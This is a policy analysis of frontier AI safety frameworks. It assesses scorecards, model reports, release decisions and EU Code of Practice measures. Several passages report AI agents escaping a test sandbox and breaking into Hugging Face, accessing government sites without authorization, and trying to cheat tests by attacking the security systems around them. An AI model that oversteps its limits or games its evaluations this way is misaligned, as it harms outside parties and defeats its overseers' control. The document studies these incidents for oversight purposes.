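Grading quality makes the rubric harder to apply consistently. Alaga and colleagues concede that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, that few people could grade credibly, and that graders may struggle to tell six quality levels apart. The rubric also doesn't weight the criteria. They suggest collecting grades by survey, or letting experts revise their grades after a workshop to discuss their reasons. They also suggest audits by someone with access to confidential information and key staff.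 Of these methods, only an audit could reliably show whether a company keeps its promises in private.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also relies on experts but has them judge conduct as well as text. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. In the framework area, the reviewers use SaferAI's indicators but assign the grades themselves and decide how much weight each indicator deserves. Other areas cover a company's tests, its models' scores on safety benchmarks, its response to serious incidents and its treatment of whistleblowers.

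This changes the ranking in at least one case. xAI got a D for its framework and the Chinese developer Z.ai got a D- without having published one, but Z.ai ranked fifth overall and xAI seventh. Z.ai got a higher letter grade than xAI only on current harms, where the reviewers criticized xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children and "nudified" people in photographs.

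Meta's whistleblowing policy is a similar case. The index grades the quality of a policy separately from the company's record, and Meta's policy scored reasonably well. But the reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing the company, and for other attempts to suppress dissent, which a grader who had read only the policy would have missed.

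The index still gives credit for some gestures, such as signing the EU Code, signing the Seoul commitments and answering the institute's own survey. Reviewers gave some companies with no published framework slightly higher framework grades for having signed safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic."

The institute also relies mostly on public information, and it admits that it often can't tell whether a company is secretive or careless. Averaging is another problem, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still received the highest framework grades despite retreating from promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) probably presents the findings in a more useful order, with the retreat in the headline and the ranking further down.

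The scorecards also disagree with one another. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the index puts Google DeepMind first. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues explain that they count explicit promises, which Meta's framework made more often, while the others also credit things like safety research. A company's rank could therefore differ by several places depending on which scorecard a reader sees.

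### Grading evidence about the model

A scorecard can also grade what companies report about their models, which is closer to evidence about the products themselves. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist McCaslin had helped create for reporting chemical and biological tests. It covers, for example, how many questions a test had, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how well human experts performed, and what result would have changed the conclusion.

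At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight. Detail varied a lot even within a single report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

The missing details could change how a reader understands a result:

- **Human comparison.** Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.
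- **Test format.** OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. When the test's creators made them find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35.
- **Sample questions.** Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but published no example. A reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

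None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. Most importantly, no company said what result would have shown its conclusion to be wrong. This is close to the first sign of checkbox compliance described earlier, a report that would read the same whatever the tests had found.

A company could add these details by writing more, just as it could add clauses to its framework. But a human comparison score or an account of the test conditions gives readers something to check the conclusion against. A company that says in advance which score would change its conclusion also makes that score harder to explain away.

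STREAM grades reporting, so a company could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test. Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, and their checklist didn't cover laboratory trials with novices or attempts to break safeguards. Leaving out novice trials matters because better reporting of question sets wouldn't make up for their absence, and according to the Future of Life Institute, no company ran such a trial for any of the flagship models in the July 2026 index.

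### Whether scores predict conduct

None of these scorecards includes a check of its scores against what the companies did afterwards. Stelling and colleagues leave comparing promises with practice to future work, but they assume the two go together when they argue that better frameworks would make companies safer. The Safety Index combines conduct and text in one grade but doesn't test whether one predicts the other.

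A researcher could run such a test by recording the scores on a certain date, listing the commitments that came due over the next year, and having people who hadn't seen the scores judge which ones each company kept. With only twelve companies, the scores would need a correlation of roughly 0.6 with later conduct before anyone could confidently rule out chance. Studying individual clauses would be more informative, for instance to see whether companies keep precise promises more often than vague ones. Whether frameworks change release decisions is a separate question, which records of those decisions would help answer.

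So far the only evidence comes from scattered cases. Anthropic had the highest score in the 65-criteria study for a policy whose central promise it later dropped, which suggests that scorecards reward clauses over substance. But xAI scored near the bottom for its safeguards, and one of its models exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, which suggests that scores do reflect substance.

The Safety Index, which stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, with a C+, because the company tested for more dangers than its competitors and worked with a wider range of outside testers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. One incident doesn't show that the grade was wrong, but the index's comments on internal use came much closer than the grade to identifying where the problem would arise. The index reported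 that outsiders had finished testing OpenAI's models only after a period of broad internal use, and it recommended that the company assess the risks of internal use beforehand.

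## Whether frameworks have changed what developers release

A company can have a well-written framework and still release every model as it would have without one, so release decisions are some of the best public evidence on checkbox compliance. They are also easy to misread, because companies delay products for many reasons, and attributing a delay to caution makes them look better than giving any other reason.

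In this reference, a release decision counts against the charge of checkbox compliance if it meets four conditions:

1. The company had written the rule before it assessed the model.
2. A finding about the model triggered the rule.
3. The company changed the release, at some cost to itself.
4. Other motives, such as publicity or fear of lawsuits, don't explain the change equally well.

Suppose a company's framework commits it to filtering weapons questions on any model that helps novices through a certain laboratory task. A new model does so, and the company launches it three weeks late because the filter isn't ready. This delay meets all four conditions, unless the company also lacked the chips to serve customers during those weeks. The condition about motives is the hardest to check because outsiders rarely know what a company would have done without its framework.

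A decision can show that a company learned from its tests even if no written rule applied. That would be evidence of the company's good judgment, but not that its framework works.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had not used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company's policy required them for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet determined to be far enough below one. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, so the policy as worded seems to have required them, but the company described them as a precaution that the policy allowed.

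The decision depended on the model. A few months earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need ASL-3, but warned that its next models might. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cites a TIME report that evaluators had found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

Anthropic added classifiers, programs that read users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow range of help with weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers used a "moderate" amount of extra computing and could block some harmless questions. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy out the model's weights, which are very large.

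Anthropic might have built a filter on weapons questions without the framework, because the filter also protects the company from scandal. But a limit on outgoing data has little publicity value, since customers never see it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began preparing the safeguards before it had a model that needed them. Karnofsky's account of researchers prioritizing the filters because of the policy also suggests that the framework made a difference.

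OpenAI did something similar on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" for biology and chemistry, a rating that required stronger safeguards before release under its framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it chose to be cautious. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous biology requests and monitored conversations for them. OpenAI had outlined its preparations in June, as its models approached the "High" threshold, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

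Both companies had rules in place and added real safeguards. But neither announced a delay, and neither concluded that it needed the safeguards until they were ready. In April 2025 OpenAI had placed o3 "on the cusp" of the same "High" threshold and released it without that rating. ChatGPT agent may have been more capable than o3, or OpenAI may have held off on the rating until the safeguards were ready, which would fit the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. A company could remove this doubt by rating a model as dangerous before the safeguards were ready, and then holding the model back.

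### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available. It gave access to a limited set of organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, an ability that would be as useful to attackers as to defenders.

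Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos was probably expensive. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, quotes Dario Amodei as writing in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Outsiders can't verify how much of its lead Anthropic lost, but it gave up sales by keeping its best model from most customers for months.

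But according to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." Under the policy, Anthropic assessed whether the model could help with known or new chemical and biological weapons, whether it was misaligned, and whether it could automate research. The restriction concerned hacking, which Anthropic tested separately and the policy's thresholds didn't cover.

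In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one reading of the footnote was that the policy had failed to gate the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might only have meant that the model posed specific threats, rather than the danger of an unexpectedly powerful general intelligence. Both can be true. The policy didn't gate the release because it had no rule for this threat, which is the kind of gap that Collman and colleagues worried about. Anthropic noticed the danger and acted even though the policy didn't require it to.

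*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* makes almost the reverse complaint, arguing that the company missed its policy's deadline for explaining how the new model affected its assessment of risk. The charge depends largely on when Anthropic first deployed the model. If the charge is right, Anthropic broke a documentation rule while withholding a model when no rule required it to, which is nearly the opposite of checkbox compliance.

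In June, Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5, which had the relevant safeguards lifted, was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework did have a threshold for hacking. A model is "Critical," the top level, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

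OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 went roughly as follows:

- **7 August:** OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls.
- **18 August:** It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.
- **28 August:** It restarted that run under new safety and security requirements.
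- **1 September:** It concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and that the safeguards were now good enough for release.
- **3 September:** It began releasing the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features.

This time OpenAI announced the danger before the safeguards were ready, and then slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models.

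OpenAI also produced evidence about the model itself. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also gave both models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. These are the company's own results, but unlike a description of a procedure, they could have come out badly.

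The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security standards. Read literally, the halt could end once the standards were written down. That condition is weaker than the one reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which said OpenAI had to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI did more than the literal text required by building and testing safeguards, but it never announced a complete halt to work on Astra.

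OpenAI also attributes the two-week pause partly to an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved, but a company would want to secure its training systems after such a break-in whatever its framework required. The pause is therefore weak evidence that the framework changed what OpenAI did.

Some of the other measures are easier to attribute to the framework. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, but for slightly weaker models it required this only in training and evaluation. It also applied its strictest security controls to work on Astra because the model might be Critical. The incident alone doesn't explain why Astra needed more protection than the models that took part in it. These measures are probably the best evidence so far that a framework changed what a company did.

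### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior.

The finding concerned a particular model, and the delay came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when the company presumably wanted something new to show. But Jain, as quoted, didn't identify the bar or tie it to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had announced in August that it required stronger evidence of aligned behavior during training, so an internal standard may well have existed. Without the standard and the test results, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model failed a rule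 or whether managers made a judgment and later described it as a rule.

The timing is also suspicious, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. But The Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen when the news came out. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorization. Another model that exceeded its instructions would have embarrassed the company and possibly cost it money.

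| Decision | Rule written first | Finding about the model | Costly change | Survives other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | Yes, though only that Anthropic couldn't rule out the need for safeguards | Moderate: computing and security work | Probably |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, with the same limit | Some, but no announced delay | Probably, though the rating may have waited for the safeguards |
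| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | Yes | Yes: months without general release | As caution, mostly; as an effect of the framework, no |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes: delays, monitoring and limited access | Partly, because the break-in prompted some of the changes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Yes: a delayed release | Unclear |

### Whether earlier models were already "Critical"

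Critics think OpenAI should have applied its "Critical" rule before Astra. In July, two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a locked-down test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to beat a cybersecurity test. For *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) asked several experts whether the models had already met the Critical threshold. If they had, OpenAI's framework required a halt in July.

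Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed that a plain reading pointed to Critical, but he saw a possible loophole because the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels," and the attack might not have used the most serious kind.

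That qualification affects only one of the two conditions. A model can also be Critical if it carries out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a well-protected target, given only a general goal by a human. Agents that broke into a company nobody had told them to attack seem to fit this fairly well. But OpenAI decides whether the condition is met, and it could still argue that Hugging Face wasn't well enough protected or that the attack wasn't new enough, both of which would be hard to settle.

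OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report once its review was finished. On 7 August it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, without explaining why the break-in hadn't changed that rating.

Despite the dispute, a Critical rating might not have added much in the first weeks. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. But a Critical rating would have publicly committed the company to a halt and given outsiders a standard for judging whether OpenAI resumed too soon.

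The more serious problem arose before the break-in. OpenAI was supposed to have safeguards against misaligned behavior when it used a High-rated model heavily inside the company. In February, it disputed that this requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, arguing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston pointed out that the models in the July attack clearly had it. OpenAI later acknowledged that it hadn't been monitoring every training and testing run that used tools. It also believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. So OpenAI probably had adequate safeguards for this attack but hadn't applied them to the test in which it occurred.

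### Thresholds redefined around a release

A company can also comply with a rule by changing it or reading it differently. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers in the same month it released Opus 4, so the model met a standard that Anthropic had just made easier. When it announced the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic listed sophisticated insider threats among the problems it would keep working on, which suggests it still thought they mattered.

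The Mythos Preview system card contains a more candid example. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" capable attackers cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that Mythos Preview and many other models already met a very literal reading of this threshold, because they made people more productive in general. It read the threshold as referring to a much larger change, such as giving attackers continuous access to a world-leading expert. The model did not cross the threshold on that reading, and Anthropic wrote that it would probably revise the policy to reflect it.

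Anthropic had evidence for its conclusion. Experts found the model good at combining published knowledge but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. Biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios in a trial, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. The literal reading would also make the threshold fairly useless, since a good search engine makes scientists more productive too.

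Still, Anthropic explained what the threshold meant in the same document that reported the model's results. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that interprets its rules after testing a model can usually find an interpretation that lets the model pass.

Thresholds are becoming harder to apply. Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied more on noisy trends and reports from its own staff. It concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model," that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It also found mistakes late in the assessment that could have led it to underestimate the model. When a rule depends this much on judgment, a company can follow it sincerely and still be wrong about whether it applies.

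OpenAI began rewriting its whole framework in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the rewrite to models approaching the framework's thresholds. OpenAI says it wants a broader approach that covers training as well as release, which would address the weakness the break-in exposed. But the rewrite could also remove the promise to halt development just as that promise becomes hard to keep. Readers will be able to check whether the new version says when development must stop, and whether it lets OpenAI end the halt merely by specifying standards.

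### Decisions since October

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced two further delays at Anthropic. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards that weren't strong enough to prevent misuse, and reports that more than 100 technical employees were moving to safety-related projects.

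Amodei's explanation makes the training delay a poor test of Anthropic's framework. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard before training the next generation of models. He added that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. So Anthropic adopted the standard at about the time it applied it, and no finding about the new model could have triggered the delay, because the model didn't exist yet. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause, which PC Gamer, in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, took as a sign that it saw little point in being careful alone. Yet it later delayed its own training, although no promise required it to.

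Critics of frameworks expected competition to prevent unilateral delays, but at least one short delay happened. However, supporters can't credit the delay to the old if-then promise.

The hold on releases fits the four conditions better, because Anthropic linked it to safeguards that models need before the public can use them. It remains unclear which threshold the models crossed and how good the safeguards must be before the hold ends. The company has also continued to sell new models. Tech Trenches notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

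Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worry that holding models back isn't enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between the models' power and human control was growing dangerously fast. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some employees wanted their companies to stop training new models, and some feared executives would put commercial interests first. OpenAI told Axios that it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said it might hold releases back even at a commercial cost, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't automatically make it safe.

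Anthropic is right about that, which limits what we can learn from release decisions. A developer could withhold a dangerous model from the public for six months while thousands of copies worked on the company's own systems. The company would look cautious if judged by its releases, even though its models might be most dangerous during those months.

### Other reasons to hold a model back

Publicity is the explanation sceptics give most often, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. Tech Trenches applies this explanation to Anthropic's November announcement, which came 11 days after the company's stock market debut. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise shows little about how costly investors thought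 the delay was, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

The prospectus is better evidence that the delay happened, because a company that misleads investors risks serious legal trouble. Tech Trenches accepts this but points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or could check when the delay ended. An evaluator working inside the company could confirm both dates without revealing anything about the model.

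A desire for publicity explains a company's announcements better than it explains expensive work that few people notice. If OpenAI really spends 20 percent more on computing to monitor its models, that would be a poor way to attract attention. An outside audit of that figure would therefore be more informative than another public promise.

Legal risk is a stronger alternative explanation, particularly for OpenAI after July. California subpoenaed the company at about the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and a lawyer would probably have advised against releasing a model that the company's own researchers thought might exceed its instructions. Legal risk explains the Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent decisions less well, because they came before any comparable incident. A framework can also increase legal risk, because a plaintiff has an easier case if a company omits a safeguard that its own published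 rules call for.

The government sometimes makes all or most of a release decision. Techzine's *OpenAI postpones GPT-5.6 and IPO* reported that US officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns, and that the government was approving access customer by customer. Someone who saw only the limited preview might have attributed the limits to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Techzine also mentions an earlier government block on Claude Fable 5. Outsiders should therefore check for official pressure before treating a restricted release as a company's own choice.

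A shortage of chips could produce much the same pattern, because a company that can't serve a large model widely might offer it to a few partners and call this caution. That could explain part of the Mythos Preview decision, but not why partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. A shortage also wouldn't lead Anthropic to block biology and hacking tasks in Fable 5 while letting everyone use the model for other tasks. Limits on particular dangerous uses are therefore better evidence of concern about safety than limits on the number of customers.

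Most of these decisions probably had several motives. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite the downsides, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that aren't obvious. A framework can matter without being the only reason for a decision. It could settle a close argument inside the company, though outsiders would rarely find out.

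The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, was similarly cautious in early 2026, judging that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain. It came before the Mythos and Astra decisions, which strengthen the case that companies will accept costs when a model alarms them. Those decisions do less to reduce the uncertainty about frameworks, because the framework didn't apply in one case and applied just after a major security failure in the other.

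A comparison with companies that have no framework can't isolate a framework's effect, because those companies differ in other ways too. Z.ai, which has published no framework, released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download. Techzine describes the model as fairly close to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai might have been more careful with a framework, or it might have written one that permitted the release. The release may also reflect that Z.ai has a different government and less revenue to lose from giving a model away.

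## Rules designed to keep attention on the model's risks

A company's decision about a release depends partly on what the rules required it to learn beforehand. One way to judge a rule is to ask whether a developer could comply without learning anything about its model. If that is possible, some developers will eventually do it. Several of the Code's provisions do fairly well by this test, though developers could still come to treat most as forms to fill in.

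### Stating in advance when the argument fails

Measure 7.2(2) requires a signatory's Model Report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report. A developer can't write useful conditions without working out which facts its argument depends on. Reed and colleagues examined three 2025 model reports, and none contained a description of a result that would have overturned its conclusion.

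Suppose Linden, an invented company, is about to release a model that is good at hacking. Linden considers the risk acceptable because the model can't finish one task, which is to take over a simulated company network in twelve stages without human help. The model fails all 40 attempts and never gets past stage seven. Even so, Linden can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 7 percent. It therefore lists three conditions that would reopen its justification:

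- This model or a similar one completes the takeover, even once.
- The model gets past stage nine in any attempt.
- Users gain a way to let the model keep notes between sessions, which it couldn't do in the tests.

Four months after the release, a university team builds a note-keeping tool, and the model completes the takeover in 3 of 40 attempts. An attacker can keep trying, and at a 7.5 percent chance per attempt, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed about 79 percent of the time, so Linden can't rely on the low success rate. It now needs evidence for a different argument, perhaps that its safeguards stop attackers from using the model this way. Without that evidence, Measure 4.2 requires Linden to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

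Linden could instead have written that its justification would fail "if the model's capabilities increased significantly." It could then reply that the model hadn't changed and that the university had merely added a tool. But Measure 7.6 also gives grounds for an update that don't depend on what the developer wrote, including access to additional tools, more computing power when the model runs, incidents involving similar models, and better test methods. An official could use these to reopen the question, although Linden would have more room to argue that the change wasn't material.

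The deadline is a weakness, because Linden only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the university's result. If Linden were adding the tool to its own product, it would have to complete a full new assessment before releasing the change.

A developer could also avoid awkward updates by not looking for reasons to make them. The AI Office has pushed against this. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reported that in July 2026 the Office told signatories that evidence of how people use a model can feed into the risk assessment. The Office also said that companies may rely on "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer accept a risk because other models already pose it, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Linden therefore couldn't easily dismiss the university's result by pointing to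 a competitor.

In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) expected companies to prepare their first Model Reports in spring 2026. Since companies don't have to publish these reports in full, the AI Office is best placed to check the conditions in them. It could review each report's list of conditions after a year to see which had occurred. If models had improved greatly and no company had reopened a justification, the conditions would probably be too loose.

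### Unexpected behavior and raw transcripts

A fixed test checks only for things its designers thought of. Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behavior and for the limits of what the model can do. They might give it an ordinary job with unusual tools and watch what else it does. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when they broke into Hugging Face. A table of scores wouldn't have revealed the more important discovery, that the models would attack an outside company to beat the test.

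A rule can't require testers to find something unexpected, so a team could chat with a model for an afternoon, report no surprises, and claim to have met the requirement. An official could ask what the testers tried, what they had expected, and whether any finding led to a new fixed test, and could also compare the company's findings with those of outsiders. A fresh team can find things even after a serious internal effort, as METR did with Claude Opus 4.6.

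Measure 7.3 requires signatories to provide at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. These let officials see some of what happened in the tests. Signatories must also include any transcript that materially affects how a reader would understand the risk.

In Linden's case, suppose 8 of the 40 attempts failed only because the simulator crashed. Five random transcripts would include at least one crash about 69 percent of the time. If there were only two crashes, the chance would fall to 24 percent. So a sample of five will probably catch a common fault but miss a rare one. An official who found one crash would have good reason to ask for all 40 transcripts.

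Linden could send its five files without anyone at the company reading them, so the measure does little to inform the developer. It mainly informs the AI Office, and it fails if nobody there opens the files. Still, a company that knows an official may read its transcripts has a reason to read them itself. The official could also choose the attempt numbers, to prevent Linden from drawing samples until it liked the result.

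### Reviewing the framework and reviewing compliance

The yearly review under Measure 1.3 must cover adequacy as well as adherence, so a company can't pass it just by running a saturated test on schedule. To assess adequacy, signatories must consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. For adherence, they must plan how to fix anything that could cause further lapses.

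Some events require a signatory to review its framework before the annual review is due. One is a serious incident or near miss that suggests the risks from the signatory's models are unacceptable, even if it involved a similar model from another company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, any signatory that tested similar agents in similar conditions arguably had to ask whether its own framework would have prevented the attack.

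The people who review a framework may be the same people who wrote it, and they can write "our measures remain appropriate" without much thought. The AI Office could make that harder by asking each company to name the weakest measure in its framework and explain what would replace it. Signatories must explain in a changelog how and why they updated the framework, which makes it harder to weaken a commitment without giving a reason, for example by changing "would" to "may".

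An outsider could do part of this work. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its framework, and that a separate review assess whether the framework is adequate. They expect compliance reviews to improve compliance, partly because people tend to do better work when they expect an audit and employees may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

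The reviewer could translate the framework into a list of controls and check each one. If a company promised to test for weapons risk before release, the reviewer might look for dated results, interview the testers and inspect the testing system. Homewood and colleagues doubt that any one type of firm has all the necessary skills. The large accounting firms know how to review compliance but have little experience of frontier AI, while organizations such as METR have the opposite problem. A joint team could cover both, but the contracts would be more complicated and it would be less clear who is responsible for the result.

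In the least demanding version of the compliance review, an accounting firm looks at documents such as public statements and organization charts and applies the framework as written. The company announces only that a review took place, and it doesn't have to delay a release, whatever the reviewer finds. A company could complete this review without anyone examining a model. In the most demanding version, domain experts join the accountants, the team has access to technical systems, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

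Homewood and colleagues themselves warn that reviews could become "mere box-ticking exercises" if the commitments are so vague that almost any conduct satisfies them. As one remedy, they suggest that reviewers list every commitment that was too unclear to check. The list would be useful even if the company had broken no commitments, because it would show which ones required little of it.

Some other problems are harder to fix. Reviewers face the same financial pressure as other paid evaluators. Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, or because a written record that the company knew of a danger could help someone sue it. Reviewers can also create security risks. In one case Homewood and colleagues cite, an Amazon Web Services insider found a flaw during a cloud security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

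### Staff who can object

Commitment 8 covers who manages systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory is presumed to comply if it meets certain conditions, including having a risk officer with no research or product role. The conditions are optional, so a signatory can divide the responsibilities in another way.

Appointing a risk officer helps a company learn about its model if the officer can commission a test that the product team doesn't want, see the results before the launch date is fixed, and take a disagreement to the board. The appointment alone isn't enough, but the resources that Measure 8.2 requires should make this possible. An official could look for one test that the officer ordered against the product team's wishes and ask for the results.

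The Code gives limited protection to staff who speak up. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, but Samwald and colleagues list non-retaliation only as one example of what that culture involves. The example concerns people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks. It may not cover an employee who shares a worry with outside researchers, which could matter in cases like OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over an outside collaboration. The Code does not affect EU whistleblower law, which applies separately.

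The anonymous staff surveys that the Code suggests could also become a formality. A company could run one every year, report that 90 percent of staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and never learn what the concerns are. It would learn more by also asking what staff think the latest assessment missed. After its survey about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic went back to selected respondents. Anonymity would help by preventing this, but it would also prevent the company from clearing up misunderstandings with them.

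The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) offers guidance on all of Commitment 8. It sets priorities for each measure but provides a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. This focus is understandable because companies need to know who is responsible for what, but it could also draw their attention to the organization chart and away from whether anyone can stop a bad decision.

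### Incidents and near misses

An incident shows a company something about its model that its tests may have missed. Christoph sees incident reports as feedback because they reveal where evaluations and documentation fell short. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made such reports mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

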